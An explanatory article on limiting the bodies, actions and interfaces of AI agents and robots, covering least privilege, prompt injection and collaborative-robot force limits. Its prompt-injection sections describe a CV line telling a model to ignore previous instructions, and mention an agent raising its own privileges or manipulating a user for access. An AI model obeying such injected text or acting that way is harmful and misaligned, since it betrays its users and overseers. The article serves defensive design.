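# Limiting what AI systems and robots can do as a deliberate safety measure

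## What it means to limit a body, an action space or an interface

Engineers can make a robot or an AI system safer by building it to do less. A manufacturer may fit a robot arm with weaker motors than it could have, and the developer of an email assistant may leave out the function that sends mail. Both choices deliberately give up some usefulness to make some accidents and attacks impossible or less damaging. Machine designers and computer security researchers were making such choices decades before today's language models, and much of the useful vocabulary comes from them. For AI systems, the open question is how much usefulness is worth giving up, and in which cases.

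A deliberate limit is a restriction that designers choose for safety even though they could have built the system without it. A cheap robot with weak motors may be just as gentle as one whose makers weakened it on purpose, but its makers didn't give up any capability for safety, so there is no trade-off to evaluate.

Designers can limit a system's embodiment, the physical form through which it acts, including its mass, speed, strength and shape. Children's scissors, for example, have rounded tips that stay blunt however carelessly a child uses them. Designers can also limit a system's action space, the set of actions it can take regardless of its knowledge or goals. A valet key starts the car but doesn't open the boot, even if the attendant knows what is inside. Finally, designers can limit a system's interface, the channels through which information enters and leaves. A glass screen at a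 bank counter similarly limits what customers and tellers can exchange to what fits in the tray.

The categories sometimes overlap. Much of the recent work concerns agents, which are language models that carry out tasks, usually over many steps, by calling tools (functions that read or change something outside the model). A web browser is part of an agent's interface because it gives the agent pages to read, but it is also part of the action space because loading a page sends a request to a server. A developer who removes the browser limits both.

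### Limits, training and monitoring

Limits are easily confused with other ways of making an AI system safer. Suppose a company wants to be sure that an agent never deletes customer records. The developers could try to keep the knowledge of how to delete records out of the model's training, train the model to refuse such requests, or have a person or a second program watch the agent and step in. Or they could limit the agent by giving it a read-only database login. The login blocks deletions whether or not the model knows the delete command, and whatever its reason for trying to use it. It also blocks any deletions the company would have wanted.

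*The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, November 2025), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, makes much the same distinction. It separates what is intrinsic to a system (its capabilities and its propensities, meaning how it tends to behave) from what is extrinsic (where people deploy it and what they let it access). The report focuses on extrinsic factors because researchers do not agree on which capabilities would let an AI system escape human control, or at what level those capabilities become dangerous, but a company can restrict a system's access, for example by withholding a login, before those questions are settled.

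Monitoring is more like a limit than training is, because it also works from outside the model, but it depends on someone looking in time. If a monitor samples one action in a hundred at random and a harmful plan takes three actions, it misses all three about 97% of the time. Human approval, where a person must confirm an action before it happens, is a mixed case. The agent cannot act alone, but the protection depends on how carefully the person reads what they are approving.

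### Design before guards, guards before warnings

Machine designers try safety measures in an order set by ISO 12100, the International Organization for Standardization's general machine-safety standard. Standards Malaysia's *Safety of machinery* (2012) reproduces the standard's 2010 edition without technical change. Designers begin with "inherently safe design", which means removing or reducing a hazard through the features of the machine itself. If that is impractical or not enough, they add guards and protective devices. Warnings and instructions come last, for any remaining risk, and may not replace the earlier steps.

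If a gap between two moving parts could crush a finger, the designer can make it too narrow for any finger to enter, or wide enough for a hand to pass through unharmed. If neither is possible, the designer can cover the gap. The weakest option is to leave it open and put up a warning sign. The options are ranked this way because a feature of the machine itself is likely to keep working, whereas experience shows that even good guards fail or people bypass them, and people may not follow instructions.

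The first step explicitly includes limits on embodiment. Standards Malaysia lists keeping the driving force low and reducing the mass or speed of moving parts to lower their kinetic energy. Kinetic energy is half the mass times the square of the speed, so halving an arm's speed removes three quarters of the energy, while halving its mass removes only half. Halving the speed also doubles the time a movement takes at constant speed, so the arm does less useful work in the same time.

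Under ISO 12100, designers aim for the greatest practicable reduction in risk, considering first safety, then the machine's ability to do its job, then ease of use, then cost. The word "practicable" is important because removing a saw's blade, for example, would eliminate the hazard but leave the saw unable to cut. Designers of agents face this problem constantly, because an agent's useful capabilities are so often the dangerous ones.

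The draft second edition, ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2025), keeps the three steps and adds unintended "self-evolving behaviour" of AI to the malfunctions that designers must consider. Public comment ran until 14 September 2026, according to DIN's *Safety of machinery* (2026), a listing from the German standards body.

### Least privilege

In computer security, the principle of least privilege limits what programs and users can do. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 survey by Saltzer and Schroeder, says that each should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Levchenko (2017) reprints their reasons in *Principles*, a set of lecture slides. The principle mainly limits the damage that an accident or error can do. It also leaves fewer programs with dangerous privileges, so there are fewer to inspect when someone suspects misuse. The survey's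 glossary distinguishes permission to read something from permission to write to it, a distinction that is still surprisingly important for making agents safe.

Under their principle of fail-safe defaults, a system should refuse access unless a rule grants it. The default matters when an administrator makes a mistake. If the administrator leaves a necessary action off a list of permitted actions, somebody cannot do their job and soon complains. With a list of forbidden actions, anything the administrator forgets stays allowed, and nobody doing ordinary work has any reason to notice.

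Least privilege is easiest to apply to a program with a known job, such as running payroll. An agent gets its job in a sentence of plain English, often a new one each time, so it is hard to specify in advance the smallest set of privileges it needs for a request like "sort out my trip to Lisbon". An agent with too few privileges will fail partway through the task, but a set broad enough for any trip will include privileges that most trips don't require.

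### Prompt injection and two kinds of safeguard

Those spare powers matter more because an agent can follow instructions that don't come from its user. Prompt injection is text planted in material an agent reads that makes it follow an attacker's instructions. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter's system that scores CVs. A candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview. The candidate doesn't need access to the system because the recruiter feeds the CV in.

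Web developers had already faced a similar attack, SQL injection, in which someone types a database command into an ordinary form field. "Parameterised queries" prevent this by keeping commands and data separate, so the database engine never runs the data as a command. A language model has no such separation. It receives the recruiter's instructions and the candidate's CV as one run of text, and predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all of it. David C concludes that prompt injection may never have a complete fix of this kind, and that developers should try to reduce its likelihood and impact.

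Filtering suspicious content, marking untrusted text and training a model to favour its developer's instructions are probabilistic safeguards, which lower the chance that an attack works. A deterministic safeguard makes an action impossible. For example, if the software around the model has no way to send mail, no message can make the model send it. The difference matters more when an attacker can try many times. If a filter stops 99% of attacks and an attacker tries 100 variants with independent chances of success, the probability that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. The true figure could be higher, because real attackers also learn from their failures.

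David C urges developers to rely more on deterministic safeguards, because an agent with tools can, at worst, do whatever an attacker could do with direct access to those tools. He repeats a rule of thumb from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, which is that when a model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. An assistant reading mail from strangers would then have only the powers its owner would give a stranger. This would restrict the assistant severely, because much of anyone's mail comes from people they would not trust with a password.

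A deterministic safeguard guarantees only that the system cannot take one action, and other actions may cause the same harm. For example, an assistant that cannot send mail but can load web addresses may still leak a secret by putting it in an address.

### Affordances and permissions

Stix and colleagues recommend that anyone setting up an agent decide separately on its affordances and its permissions. Affordances are the "environmental resources and opportunities for affecting the world" available to a system, such as a connection to an email service. Permissions are authorisations to use the system's capabilities through those affordances. For example, an agent might have access to a social media site and be able to read posts there, without permission to publish any. An agent can also have permission to publish but be unable to use it because it cannot reach the site.

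For each affordance, they advise asking whether the task needs it, then working through every action it would make possible and what could go wrong with each. A system that can create cloud accounts and manage credentials, for instance, could allocate computing resources to itself or raise its own privileges. If the task does need the affordance, permissions can narrow it. They advise granting the minimum and weighing the benefits of any wider permission against the loss of human oversight. An agent with permission to run any code on a machine, for example, can do so without its user knowing.

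OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security, divides the problem similarly. Its *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* attributes the problem to excessive functionality, permissions or autonomy. An earlier edition, *LLM08*, gives the example of an assistant that a malicious email tricks into sending spam. To prevent this, the developer could use a plugin that can only read mail, log in to the mail service with read-only rights, or require the user to review each draft and press send.

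Restricting both the plugin and the login guards against a mistake in either one. If a developer later adds a send function to the plugin, the read-only login still blocks sending. The read-only plugin still has no send function if someone gives the login too many permissions. This is a good reason to make the two decisions separately. However, the *Playbook* supports its advice only with argument and doesn't measure how much harm it would prevent or how much work would be lost. Stix and colleagues acknowledge that such restrictions make a system less useful.

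### When a limit pays

A limit pays when the fall in expected harm exceeds the value of the work lost. Expected harm is the probability of each failure times its severity, summed over all the failures. Write p and s for the yearly frequency and the cost of a failure without the limit, q and t for the same quantities with it, and C for the yearly capability cost. The limit is worth having when

Σ (p·s − q·t) > C

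The sum should include any failure that the limit itself creates, such as an urgent reply that sits unsent.

In an invented example, a small firm's email assistant answers 2,000 messages a year. One version sends its replies itself. The other can only save drafts, so an employee has to read each one and press send, which takes 30 seconds. At £60 an hour, the capability cost of this limit is £1,000 a year.

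The version that sends its own replies makes four bad ones a year, each costing the firm £50. An employee reading drafts would catch three of them, saving £150. Attackers also send ten emails a year to get the assistant to forward customer files to a stranger. It complies with one in 100, which means one £5,000 leak every ten years on average. The employee would catch nine in ten of these drafts, cutting the expected harm from leaks from £500 a year to £50. The limit therefore prevents £600 of expected harm a year but costs £1,000, so the firm should let the assistant send.

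Other figures give other answers:

| Hostile emails the assistant acts on | Cost of one leak | Yearly fall in expected harm | Yearly work lost | Does the limit pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | £5,000 | £600 | £1,000 | No |
| 1 in 50 | £5,000 | £1,050 | £1,000 | Barely |
| 1 in 100 | £10,000 | £1,050 | £1,000 | Barely |
| 1 in 1,000 | £5,000 | £195 | £1,000 | No |
| 1 in 1,000 | £200,000 | £1,950 | £1,000 | Yes |

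Doubling either the failure rate or the severity is enough to change whether the limit is worthwhile. The last two rows describe an assistant ten times better at resisting attack. With that assistant, the limit wastes an employee's time at a firm with little to lose, but it is still worthwhile at a firm that holds, say, medical records, and would remain so until the assistant acted on fewer than about one hostile email in 2,100.

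The firm can time its employee, but it cannot measure how often next year's attackers will succeed. Machine designers have the same problem. Standards Malaysia says that in many applications risk can only be estimated qualitatively, and warns that an absence of accidents does not show that the risk is low. The break-even point helps because the firm only has to judge whether a leak could plausibly be that likely, not estimate its exact probability. Even this comparison is no use in extreme cases. Stix and colleagues would rule out some deployments, such as direct control of nuclear weapons, whatever the benefits and safeguards.

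The sum also leaves out how people respond to a limit, and their response sometimes brings a gain. Suppose a cautious owner of the sending version spends four minutes of each working day checking what went out. Over 250 days, that time is worth another £1,000. If the draft-only version makes the check unnecessary, the limit costs nothing overall. Similarly, limiting a factory robot's force can let people work beside it without a fence.

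People also bypass limits. Under ISO 12100, designers have to consider the incentive to defeat a protective measure, for instance when it slows production or is awkward to use. In the row where a leak costs £10,000, the limit is barely worth its cost. If, after some months, the employee stops reading and clicks through each draft in ten seconds, catching only one bad draft in five, reviewing costs £333 a year and prevents £240 of expected harm. The limit is then a net loss, even though the assistant hasn't changed. AI systems may also pose a problem that designers of machine guards did not have to plan for. Stix and colleagues raise the possibility that a more advanced system might manipulate a poorly informed user into granting it the access it lacks.

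## Factory robots held below the pain threshold

Industrial robot arms have traditionally worked behind fences, because they are heavy and fast and most cannot detect that they have hit someone. Over the past two decades, manufacturers have also sold collaborative robots, or cobots, which are lighter arms with rounded edges and sensors that register a collision. A factory can run a cobot without a fence, so a worker can hand it a part or clear a jam without shutting down the cell. The arm has to move slowly enough that a collision does no harm, but the savings from not needing a fence might make up for the lost speed.

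*Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026) compares successive editions of ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots. The 2011 edition named four ways for people and robots to share a space but gave almost no detail, which ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification, added in 2016. In a safety-rated monitored stop, the robot stands still while a person is in the shared area. In hand guiding, the person steers the arm by hand. Speed and separation monitoring uses sensors to slow or stop the robot as someone approaches. Power and force limiting is the only mode that allows a moving robot to hit someone, as long as force and pressure stay below set thresholds. ISO 12100, which ranks safety measures, classes a fence as a guard and a lighter or slower arm as inherently safe design.

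### Where the thresholds come from

The thresholds began as a study of pain. As Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026), in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, explain, researchers at the University of Mainz pressed an instrument against 29 places on the bodies of 100 healthy adults and recorded when each person first felt pain. The specification combines their results with earlier recommendations from German workplace insurers. For each region it also gives a stiffness (the force needed to compress the tissue by a millimetre) and an effective mass (how much of the body has to move for that region to recoil). Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi (2023), in *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction Through Variable Impedance Control Based on ISO/TS 15066*, reproduce the figures, including these:

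| Body region | Greatest force (N) | Stiffness (N/mm) | Effective mass (kg) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face | 65 | 75 | 4.4 |
| Chest | 140 | 25 | 40 |
| Back and shoulders | 210 | 35 | 40 |
| Hands and fingers | 140 | 75 | 0.6 |
| Thighs and knees | 220 | 50 | 75 |

A force of 140 N is roughly the weight of a 14 kg suitcase. The chest and the hand have the same force limit, but the hand is three times as stiff, so it can absorb only a third as much energy before the force reaches that limit. A man's thigh weighs about 10 kg, but the specification gives it an effective mass of 75 kg, the weight of a whole person, because someone standing on a leg can't easily pull it away.

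The forces in the table are for quasi-static contact, in which the robot traps a body part against something and keeps pressing. In transient contact, the blow lasts less than half a second and the body part can recoil. People tolerate brief forces better, so the specification doubles the limit for transient contact everywhere except the face, skull and forehead. The doubling comes from other experiments, as the Mainz researchers measured only slow pressure.

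### From a force to a speed

A robot's controller can't directly enforce a limit on force, because the force depends on a collision that hasn't happened yet, but it can enforce a limit on speed. The specification converts the force limit into a speed limit by modeling the robot and the body part as two masses connected by a spring, which represents the person's tissue.

Suppose a robot of effective mass m_robot moves at speed v towards a body part of mass m_human that is at rest. The spring compresses until both masses are moving at the same speed. Momentum is conserved, so that common speed is

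v\* = v · m_robot / (m_robot + m_human)

At that moment the spring is at its shortest and the force is at its peak. The kinetic energy that has gone into the spring is the difference between the robot's energy before the collision and the energy of the two masses moving together:

½ · m_robot · v² − ½ · (m_robot + m_human) · v\*² = ½ · μ · v²

where μ = 1/(1/m_human + 1/m_robot) is called the reduced mass. A spring of stiffness k that pushes back with force F holds energy E = F²/(2k). Setting the two energies equal, with F at its permitted maximum, gives the greatest permitted speed:

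v = F / √(k · μ)

For the robot's effective mass, the specification takes half the mass of its moving parts plus the whole of whatever it is carrying.

Take a blow to the chest. The stiffness is 25 N/mm, or 25,000 N/m, and the doubled force limit is 280 N, so the tissue may absorb 280²/50,000, or about 1.6 joules. Kirschner, Mansfeld and colleagues (2022), in *ISO/TS 15066*, give effective masses of 5.54 kg for a light arm made by Franka Emika and 10.87 kg for the larger UR10e from Universal Robots. A conventional industrial arm, the KUKA Cybertech, weighs about 255 kg, so its effective mass is at most about 128 kg. With nothing in their grippers, the three arms may move at these speeds:

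| Arm | Effective mass | Chest free to recoil (280 N) | Chest trapped (140 N) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Franka Emika | 5.5 kg | 0.80 m/s | 0.38 m/s |
| UR10e | 10.9 kg | 0.61 m/s | 0.27 m/s |
| KUKA Cybertech | 128 kg | 0.32 m/s | 0.08 m/s |

In the last column the chest cannot move, which is equivalent to the person having infinite mass, so μ is the robot's effective mass. The permitted speed then varies inversely with the square root of μ, so an arm needs a quarter of the effective mass to move twice as fast. The Franka arm has about half the effective mass of the UR10e and may move 40% faster against a trapped chest, but only a third faster against a free one.

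Lightness matters less in a free collision because the person's own mass limits the force. According to the formula, even an infinitely heavy robot could hit a free chest at 0.28 m/s without exceeding 280 N. It would then keep moving and push the person along, perhaps into a wall, and Zanella and colleagues warn that the energy left after the impact can itself be dangerous. A load also removes much of the advantage of a light arm. Carrying the full 12.5 kg payload lowers the UR10e's speed limit for a free chest from 0.61 to 0.46 m/s.

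### Padding the arm

Designers can soften a robot instead of slowing it down. Svarny, Rozlivek and colleagues tested this in *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces* (2022), using AIRSKIN, a set of airtight pads that cover a robot. Touching a pad raises the air pressure inside it, and a sensor then sends the robot a stop signal. Two of the researchers work for Blue Danube Robotics, which makes the pads.

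The team drove a UR10e, a KUKA LBR iiwa (another collaborative arm) and the KUKA Cybertech into a force-measuring device that imitates the back of a hand. They bolted the device down to represent a trapped hand, or mounted it on a 5.3 kg sliding carriage to represent a free one. The team tested speeds between 0.2 and 0.7 m/s. The arms were bare, fitted with a pad that cushioned the blow but sent no signal, or fitted with a pad wired to one of the robot's stop functions. The team reports 2,250 collisions, although the datasets it lists add up to 2,025.

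When the device was free to move, padding alone reduced the peak force by about 40% on the UR10e, 45% on the iiwa and 46% on the Cybertech. Connecting the stop signal made almost no further difference, presumably because the impact ended before braking could help. Even without padding, the Cybertech stayed under the 280 N limit in these collisions.

How the robot stopped mattered much more when the hand was trapped. On the UR10e, padding alone reduced the peak force by only 6%. A pad wired to the ordinary safeguard stop reduced it by 10%, and one wired to the emergency stop by 56%. The robot reacted about equally quickly with both stops, so the difference came from how it braked. The iiwa's joint torque sensors can also trigger a stop, but even with them set to trigger its hardest stop, the robot could still produce nearly 400 N without a pad. Padding alone reduced its peak force by 32%,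 and a pad wired to that same stop reduced it by 40%.

The measured speed limits for a trapped hand were well above the calculated ones. The ranges below cover three directions of impact:

| Arm | Limit by the specification's formula | Measured limit, bare | Measured limit, pad wired to the hardest available stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| UR10e | 0.13 m/s | under 0.2 to 0.3 m/s | 0.45 to 0.5 m/s |
| KUKA iiwa | 0.16 m/s | under 0.2 to 0.25 m/s | 0.35 to 0.45 m/s |

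It is tempting to credit the skin with the UR10e's whole improvement from 0.13 to 0.45 m/s, but the bare arm was already safe at 0.25 to 0.3 m/s in two of the three directions. Except with the emergency stop, the UR10e sprang back after a collision, so it didn't press on the hand for long enough for the stricter 140 N limit to apply. The emergency stop held the joints still and left the hand clamped, but with a force below 140 N. Some of the gain therefore came from measuring the robot instead of relying on the formula. (Svarny and colleagues also assumed an effective mass of 15 kg for this arm, where Kirschner and colleagues calculated 10.87 kg, which makes the formula's limit lower.)

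A simple extension of the formula accounts for much of the padding's effect. The formula allows a trapped hand to absorb 140²/150,000, or 0.13 joules. A pad with a stiffness of 3,000 N/m that compresses by 16 mm absorbs ½ × 3,000 × 0.016², or 0.38 joules, about three times as much. Together, the hand and pad can absorb about four times as much energy as the hand alone, which doubles the permitted speed from 0.13 to 0.26 m/s. The rest of the gain comes partly from the emergency stop and partly from the formula's conservatism, which the tests on the bare arm had already shown.

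A skin costs between €9,000 and €16,000, depending on the robot, and has a guaranteed life of ten years. The most abrupt kind of stop, which cuts the power immediately, produced the iiwa's best results, but the manufacturer advises against it because frequent use could damage the robot. Svarny and colleagues recommend the emergency-stop setting for the UR10e only where collisions are rare.

### Disputes over the thresholds

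A collision within the thresholds can still be painful. In *Assessment of Pain Onset and Maximum Bearable Pain Thresholds*, a 2022 study, Han and colleagues found that pain began below the specification's limits, while the most pain their subjects could bear lay above them. Very few of the subjects who reached their maximum bearable pain had even minor bruising. Following the specification, the study used the third quartile of its measurements, so a limit set at the onset of pain would leave about three people in four feeling some pain before the robot reached it. *The influence of contact body size on superficial and deep tissue pain* adds that pain also depends on the size of the object and the person's build. In one earlier study, obese people had significantly lower thresholds.

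Pain is a strange measure for a safety standard meant to prevent injury. Kirschner and colleagues argue that pain thresholds do not reflect how badly a collision could hurt someone. Zanella and colleagues agree that pain and injury differ, but defend pain as a cautious substitute because it normally begins before any damage. The alternative is to measure mild injuries, but existing injury data come mostly from corpses, crash-test dummies and reconstructed accidents, which are a poor guide to bruising in living people. That seems a good reason to keep the pain thresholds for now, provided nobody mistakes them for the point at which injury begins.

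The conversion from force to speed is more worrying. Zanella and colleagues point out that for a trapped body part, the specification halves the permitted force but still calculates the speed limit as if the body part could recoil. For a hand and the Franka arm, this gives a limit of 0.69 m/s, about three times the 0.22 m/s that the formula gives if the hand cannot move. The error is largest for the neck, arms and hands, because they have small effective masses and moving normally spares them much of the force.

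Kirschner and colleagues tested the formula on four collaborative arms and found errors in both directions. When they treated a trapped hand as free to move, the formula gave speeds of around 1.25 m/s, which they didn't test because they expected forces above the 500 N their instrument could take. Treating the hand as immovable gave speeds of 0.28 to 0.40 m/s, which should have produced 280 N, but the measured forces ranged from 228 to 427 N. For the back, the formula usually overestimated the force, often by more than 100 N, so it would slow the robot unnecessarily.

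One cause is the rule that half of a robot's moving mass takes part in a collision. The true figure depends on the arm's posture and the direction of the blow, so the rule is too strict in some positions and too lax in others. Benzi, Ferraguti and Secchi (2023), in *Energy Tank-based Control Framework for Satisfying the ISO/TS 15066 Constraint*, also blame the assumption that the robot and the person do not bounce apart. Zanella and colleagues reply that this makes no difference, because the force peaks before they start to bounce apart. They are right about the model derived above, which does not need that assumption.

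### From safe robots to safe applications

A speed limit that is safe for a rounded gripper does not protect people from a blade. *A new integrated hybrid technique for risk assessment in human-robot collaboration* describes experiments in which researchers at the German Aerospace Center fitted lightweight robots with knives and screwdrivers. Without collision detection, the tools penetrated deep into soft tissue. Where pressure is the limiting factor, halving the contact area halves the permitted speed, so even switching to a narrower gripper can make a safe movement unsafe with the same arm and program.

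The 2025 edition of ISO 10218 therefore replaces the term "collaborative robot" with "collaborative applications", which include the arm, the tool, the workpiece and the task. Buying a cobot is no longer evidence of safety by itself. The United States adopted the change in its own version of the standard, as van der Hoeven (2025) reports in *ANSI and A3 Publish Revised R15.06 Industrial Robot Safety Standard*.

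Hartmann and colleagues find that the new edition absorbs most of ISO/TS 15066 without changing its force and pressure limits. The table of limits is still formally informative rather than binding, but the main text refers to it and now requires the companies that install robots to measure the forces and pressures of contact. Installers therefore have to check the formula's result against a real collision, which makes the formula's weaknesses less dangerous but each installation more expensive.

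Another change benefits makers of very weak robots. Arms that weigh no more than 10 kg, exert at most 50 N and move no faster than 0.25 m/s form a new Class I. Their safety electronics may meet a lower reliability standard, because a robot this light and weak cannot do much damage even if the electronics fail. The limits on stronger arms often exist only in software, and the new edition requires protection against unauthorised changes to safety settings and, where an attack could endanger people, against network intruders.

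### Does removing the fence pay for the limit?

Keeping a robot below the pain threshold can make it much slower. Zanella and colleagues calculated how fast a Franka arm could move if its effective mass and the body part it might hit were known, and nothing could trap the person. For contact with a person's upper arm, the limit averaged 1.68 m/s. Most factories have no sensors that can reliably provide this information, so they have to assume the worst case, a face trapped against something. The limit is then 0.10 m/s, about 6% of the upper-arm figure.

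These speeds are calculated, not measured on a production line, and a robot that spends most of its cycle gripping or waiting is slowed much less overall. The most favourable figure that Zanella and colleagues quote, from Julie Shah's 2011 doctoral thesis at MIT, is a reduction of up to 50% in cycle time when people work with robots. But the comparison is with people working without robots, so it doesn't show whether a slow robot in the open produces more than a fast one behind a fence.

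Whether removing the fence makes up for the slower speed depends largely on how often someone has to enter the cell. In an invented example, an arm travels one metre per cycle and could move at 1 m/s behind a fence, but each visit by a worker would stop it for a minute. At the UR10e's calculated limit of 0.13 m/s, the unfenced arm loses 6.7 seconds per cycle, so it gets more done only if someone would otherwise enter the fenced cell more than about once every nine cycles. With a skin and a limit of 0.45 m/s, it loses 1.2 seconds per cycle, and the threshold falls to about one visit every 49 cycles. Removing the fence can therefore make up for the speed limit where people and robots constantly exchange parts, but not where a worker only refills a hopper twice a day.

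A factory can also remove the fence without making the robot permanently slow. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024) notes that most force-limiting methods slow the arm even when everyone is far away, and describes systems that use speed and separation monitoring until someone comes close. In these systems, the force limit has to justify the lost speed only while a person is within reach. Hartmann and colleagues expect monitoring or ordinary separation to remain the better choice for many fast applications.

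The available injury figures are not enough to show whether the exchange is safe. Suresh, Konda and colleagues (2026), in *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001-2020*, found that 75.7% of claims involved robotic arms for collaborative applications in a shared workspace. The claims cost more than $8.3 million in total. Most of the period came before the 2016 specification, however, and comparing injury rates under the two arrangements would require knowing how many hours people worked beside each kind of robot. *Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (2024) identified 77 robot accidents in severe injury reports to the US workplace safety regulator between 2015 and 2022. The 54 that involved stationary robots mainly caused finger amputations and fractures to the head and torso, which are far more severe than the pain thresholds would permit.

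Checking the forces also takes time. Kirschner and colleagues needed about 0.87 hours to find a safe speed for one contact point and one part of the body. Three contact points and two body parts take about 5.2 hours, and someone has to repeat the work whenever the cell changes. In the invented example, 313 visits to a fenced robot would lose the same amount of time. This matters little to a factory that makes the same part all year, but Kirschner and colleagues consider the approach uneconomical for a workshop that changes products every week. Yet Zanella and colleagues expect cobots to make such small, varied batches affordable.

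## Home robots built light or kept out of the home

Factory installers can measure how hard a robot hits before anyone works beside it, and they know roughly who will work there. Nobody takes that measurement in a home, where the robot may meet a toddler, a dog or someone unsteady on their feet. In response, 1X, a Norwegian-American company, built a light, soft humanoid called NEO, and Hello Robot, in California, built Stretch, which has wheels and a single arm. Unitree in China and Agility Robotics in the United States instead decided that their humanoids should work in industry first.

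### Limbs that give way

1X's order page, *NEO*, lists the robot as 5 feet 6 inches (1.68 m) tall and 66 lb (30 kg). The company's earlier robot, EVE, weighed 196 lb (89 kg), according to IoT World Today's *Humanoid Robot Designed to Automate Home Chores*. But 1X says NEO can lift 154 lb (70 kg), more than twice its own weight. A light body reduces the harm from a blow, but it gives much less protection to someone whose hand is caught in a strong grip.

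The weight of a limb is only part of what a person feels when it hits them, because the motor behind the joint also has to stop. Suppose a gearbox makes the motor turn N times for each turn of the joint. If the joint turns at speed ω, the motor's rotor turns at N·ω, and its kinetic energy is

½ · J · (N·ω)² = ½ · (N²·J) · ω²

where J is the rotor's moment of inertia, its resistance to speeding up or slowing down. At the joint, the rotor therefore acts as if its inertia were N² times greater. A 100:1 gearbox multiplies it by 10,000 and a 5:1 gearbox by only 25. Hello Robot's *Robot Safety Guide*, written for an earlier Stretch, gives a ratio of about 5:1 for the main joints. NEO's motors pull on tendons instead of driving the joints through gears, and 1X describes these drives as low-inertia.

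Low gearing also makes a joint backdrivable, meaning that a person can push the limb and turn the motor backwards. The limb yields, and the controller can detect the contact from the motor's current without a separate force sensor. But a motor with less gearing exerts less turning force, so the designer needs a better motor to do the same work. That may be why 1X emphasises its motors. Oitzman (2025), in *NEO humanoid designed for household use, available for preorder*, reports the company's claim that its motors have the highest torque density in the world.

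Yielding joints don't protect a finger that gets between two moving parts, so 1X also covers the joints and says that NEO has no pinch points. A shell of soft polymer lattice surrounds the whole body. These features all count as inherently safe design under ISO 12100 because they work whatever the software is doing.

### Speed matters more than weight

Comparing kinetic energies shows how much a light body achieves by itself. The speeds below are 1X's, and the 1 kg hand is an assumption:

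| What is moving | Mass | Speed | Kinetic energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| NEO, walking | 30 kg | 1.4 m/s | 29 J |
| A robot as heavy as EVE, at the same pace | 89 kg | 1.4 m/s | 87 J |
| One hand at NEO's top hand speed | 1 kg | 8.0 m/s | 32 J |
| NEO, running at its top speed | 30 kg | 6.2 m/s | 577 J |

Cutting the weight from 89 to 30 kg removes two thirds of the kinetic energy at the same speed, but letting the lighter robot run instead of walk multiplies the remaining energy by almost 20. When running, NEO has 577 J, as much as if it had fallen from a height of two metres. Even at walking speed, if NEO were a rigid block, hitting someone's chest would put about 17 J into the collision, ten times what the factory specification allows, so its soft shell and yielding joints have a lot of energy to absorb.

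A speed limit would add very little time to NEO's work in the home. Notebookcheck's *Humanoid home robot tested* reports that in a *Wall Street Journal* trial, NEO took 67 seconds to fetch a bottle of water from a fridge a few steps away. The main difficulty was opening the door. If the fridge was five metres away, running there and back at full speed instead of walking would have saved less than six seconds. A cap at walking pace would remove 95% of the running robot's kinetic energy. 1X's page lists the top speeds but no lower limit for indoor use.

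Moving slowly can also make a robot better at its work. In Quanta Magazine's *Why Do Humanoid Robots Still Struggle With the Small Stuff?* (2026), the MIT researcher Pulkit Agrawal compares a stiff, heavy robot handling objects to someone moving a chair with a car, which is possible if they drive slowly enough. Limiting the speed of every limb is harder to justify, because a two-legged robot may have to swing a foot quickly to avoid falling.

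1X's chief executive, Bernt Børnich, says that NEO can't pick up anything very heavy, hot or sharp, according to Road to VR's *In-home Helper Robot ‘NEO’ Uses Remote VR Operators to Help with Chores*. That rules out a good deal of cooking. But a hand that can hold a spoon can presumably hold a knife, so this looks like a rule that software or an operator has to enforce. If so, unlike a covered joint, it fails whenever they don't recognise the object.

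### A head injury score without a test

The only injury measure on 1X's page is a Head Injury Criterion (HIC) below 250. Car-safety engineers use this score to estimate the danger of a blow from the acceleration of a dummy's head:

HIC = max over t₁ and t₂ of (t₂ − t₁) · [average of a(t) between t₁ and t₂]^2.5

Here a is the acceleration in multiples of gravity, and t₁ and t₂ are the start and end, in seconds, of whichever stretch of the impact gives the highest score. Testers usually limit that stretch to 15 or 36 milliseconds. An acceleration of 49 g lasting 15 milliseconds scores about 250, well below the 700 that US crash rules allow over 15 milliseconds for a dummy the size of an average man.

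Padding works so well because the score depends on average acceleration raised to the power of 2.5. If a soft shell makes the same change in the head's speed take twice as long, the average acceleration halves and the score falls by a factor of 2^1.5, or about 2.8. The exponent also makes the score very sensitive to speed. If the contact behaves like a spring, its duration stays the same at any speed and the acceleration rises in proportion to speed. Going from a walk at 1.4 m/s to a run at 6.2 m/s then multiplies the score by about 41, so a robot that scores 250 at a walk would score over 10,000 at a run.

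1X doesn't give the speed of its test or say which part of the robot struck the head, so either a very gentle robot or a dangerous one could have produced the figure. The figure also doesn't measure slow crushing, because a head trapped against a wall hardly accelerates and would score close to zero however hard the robot pressed.

There is little independent evidence about NEO's safety. The *Wall Street Journal* trial tested how well a predecessor of the model for sale did housework, and nobody measured a collision. Daring Fireball's *Joanna Stern on the 1X Neo* (2025) quotes the reviewer's account that the robot took two minutes to fold a shirt and nearly fell over while closing the dishwasher. Failure First's directory entry, *1X Technologies*, records no public safety white paper from 1X.

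### Why a balancing robot has no simple stop

Near-falls matter because the usual last resort is to switch the machine off, and a humanoid may fall when its power is cut. An object is statically stable if its centre of mass lies above the area enclosed by its points of contact with the floor. A table is statically stable, and so is a robot on a wide wheeled base, with or without power. A humanoid stays upright by constantly adjusting the forces in its legs. During a step its centre of mass may not be above its feet at all, and even when it stands still, its knees can fold once the motors stop.

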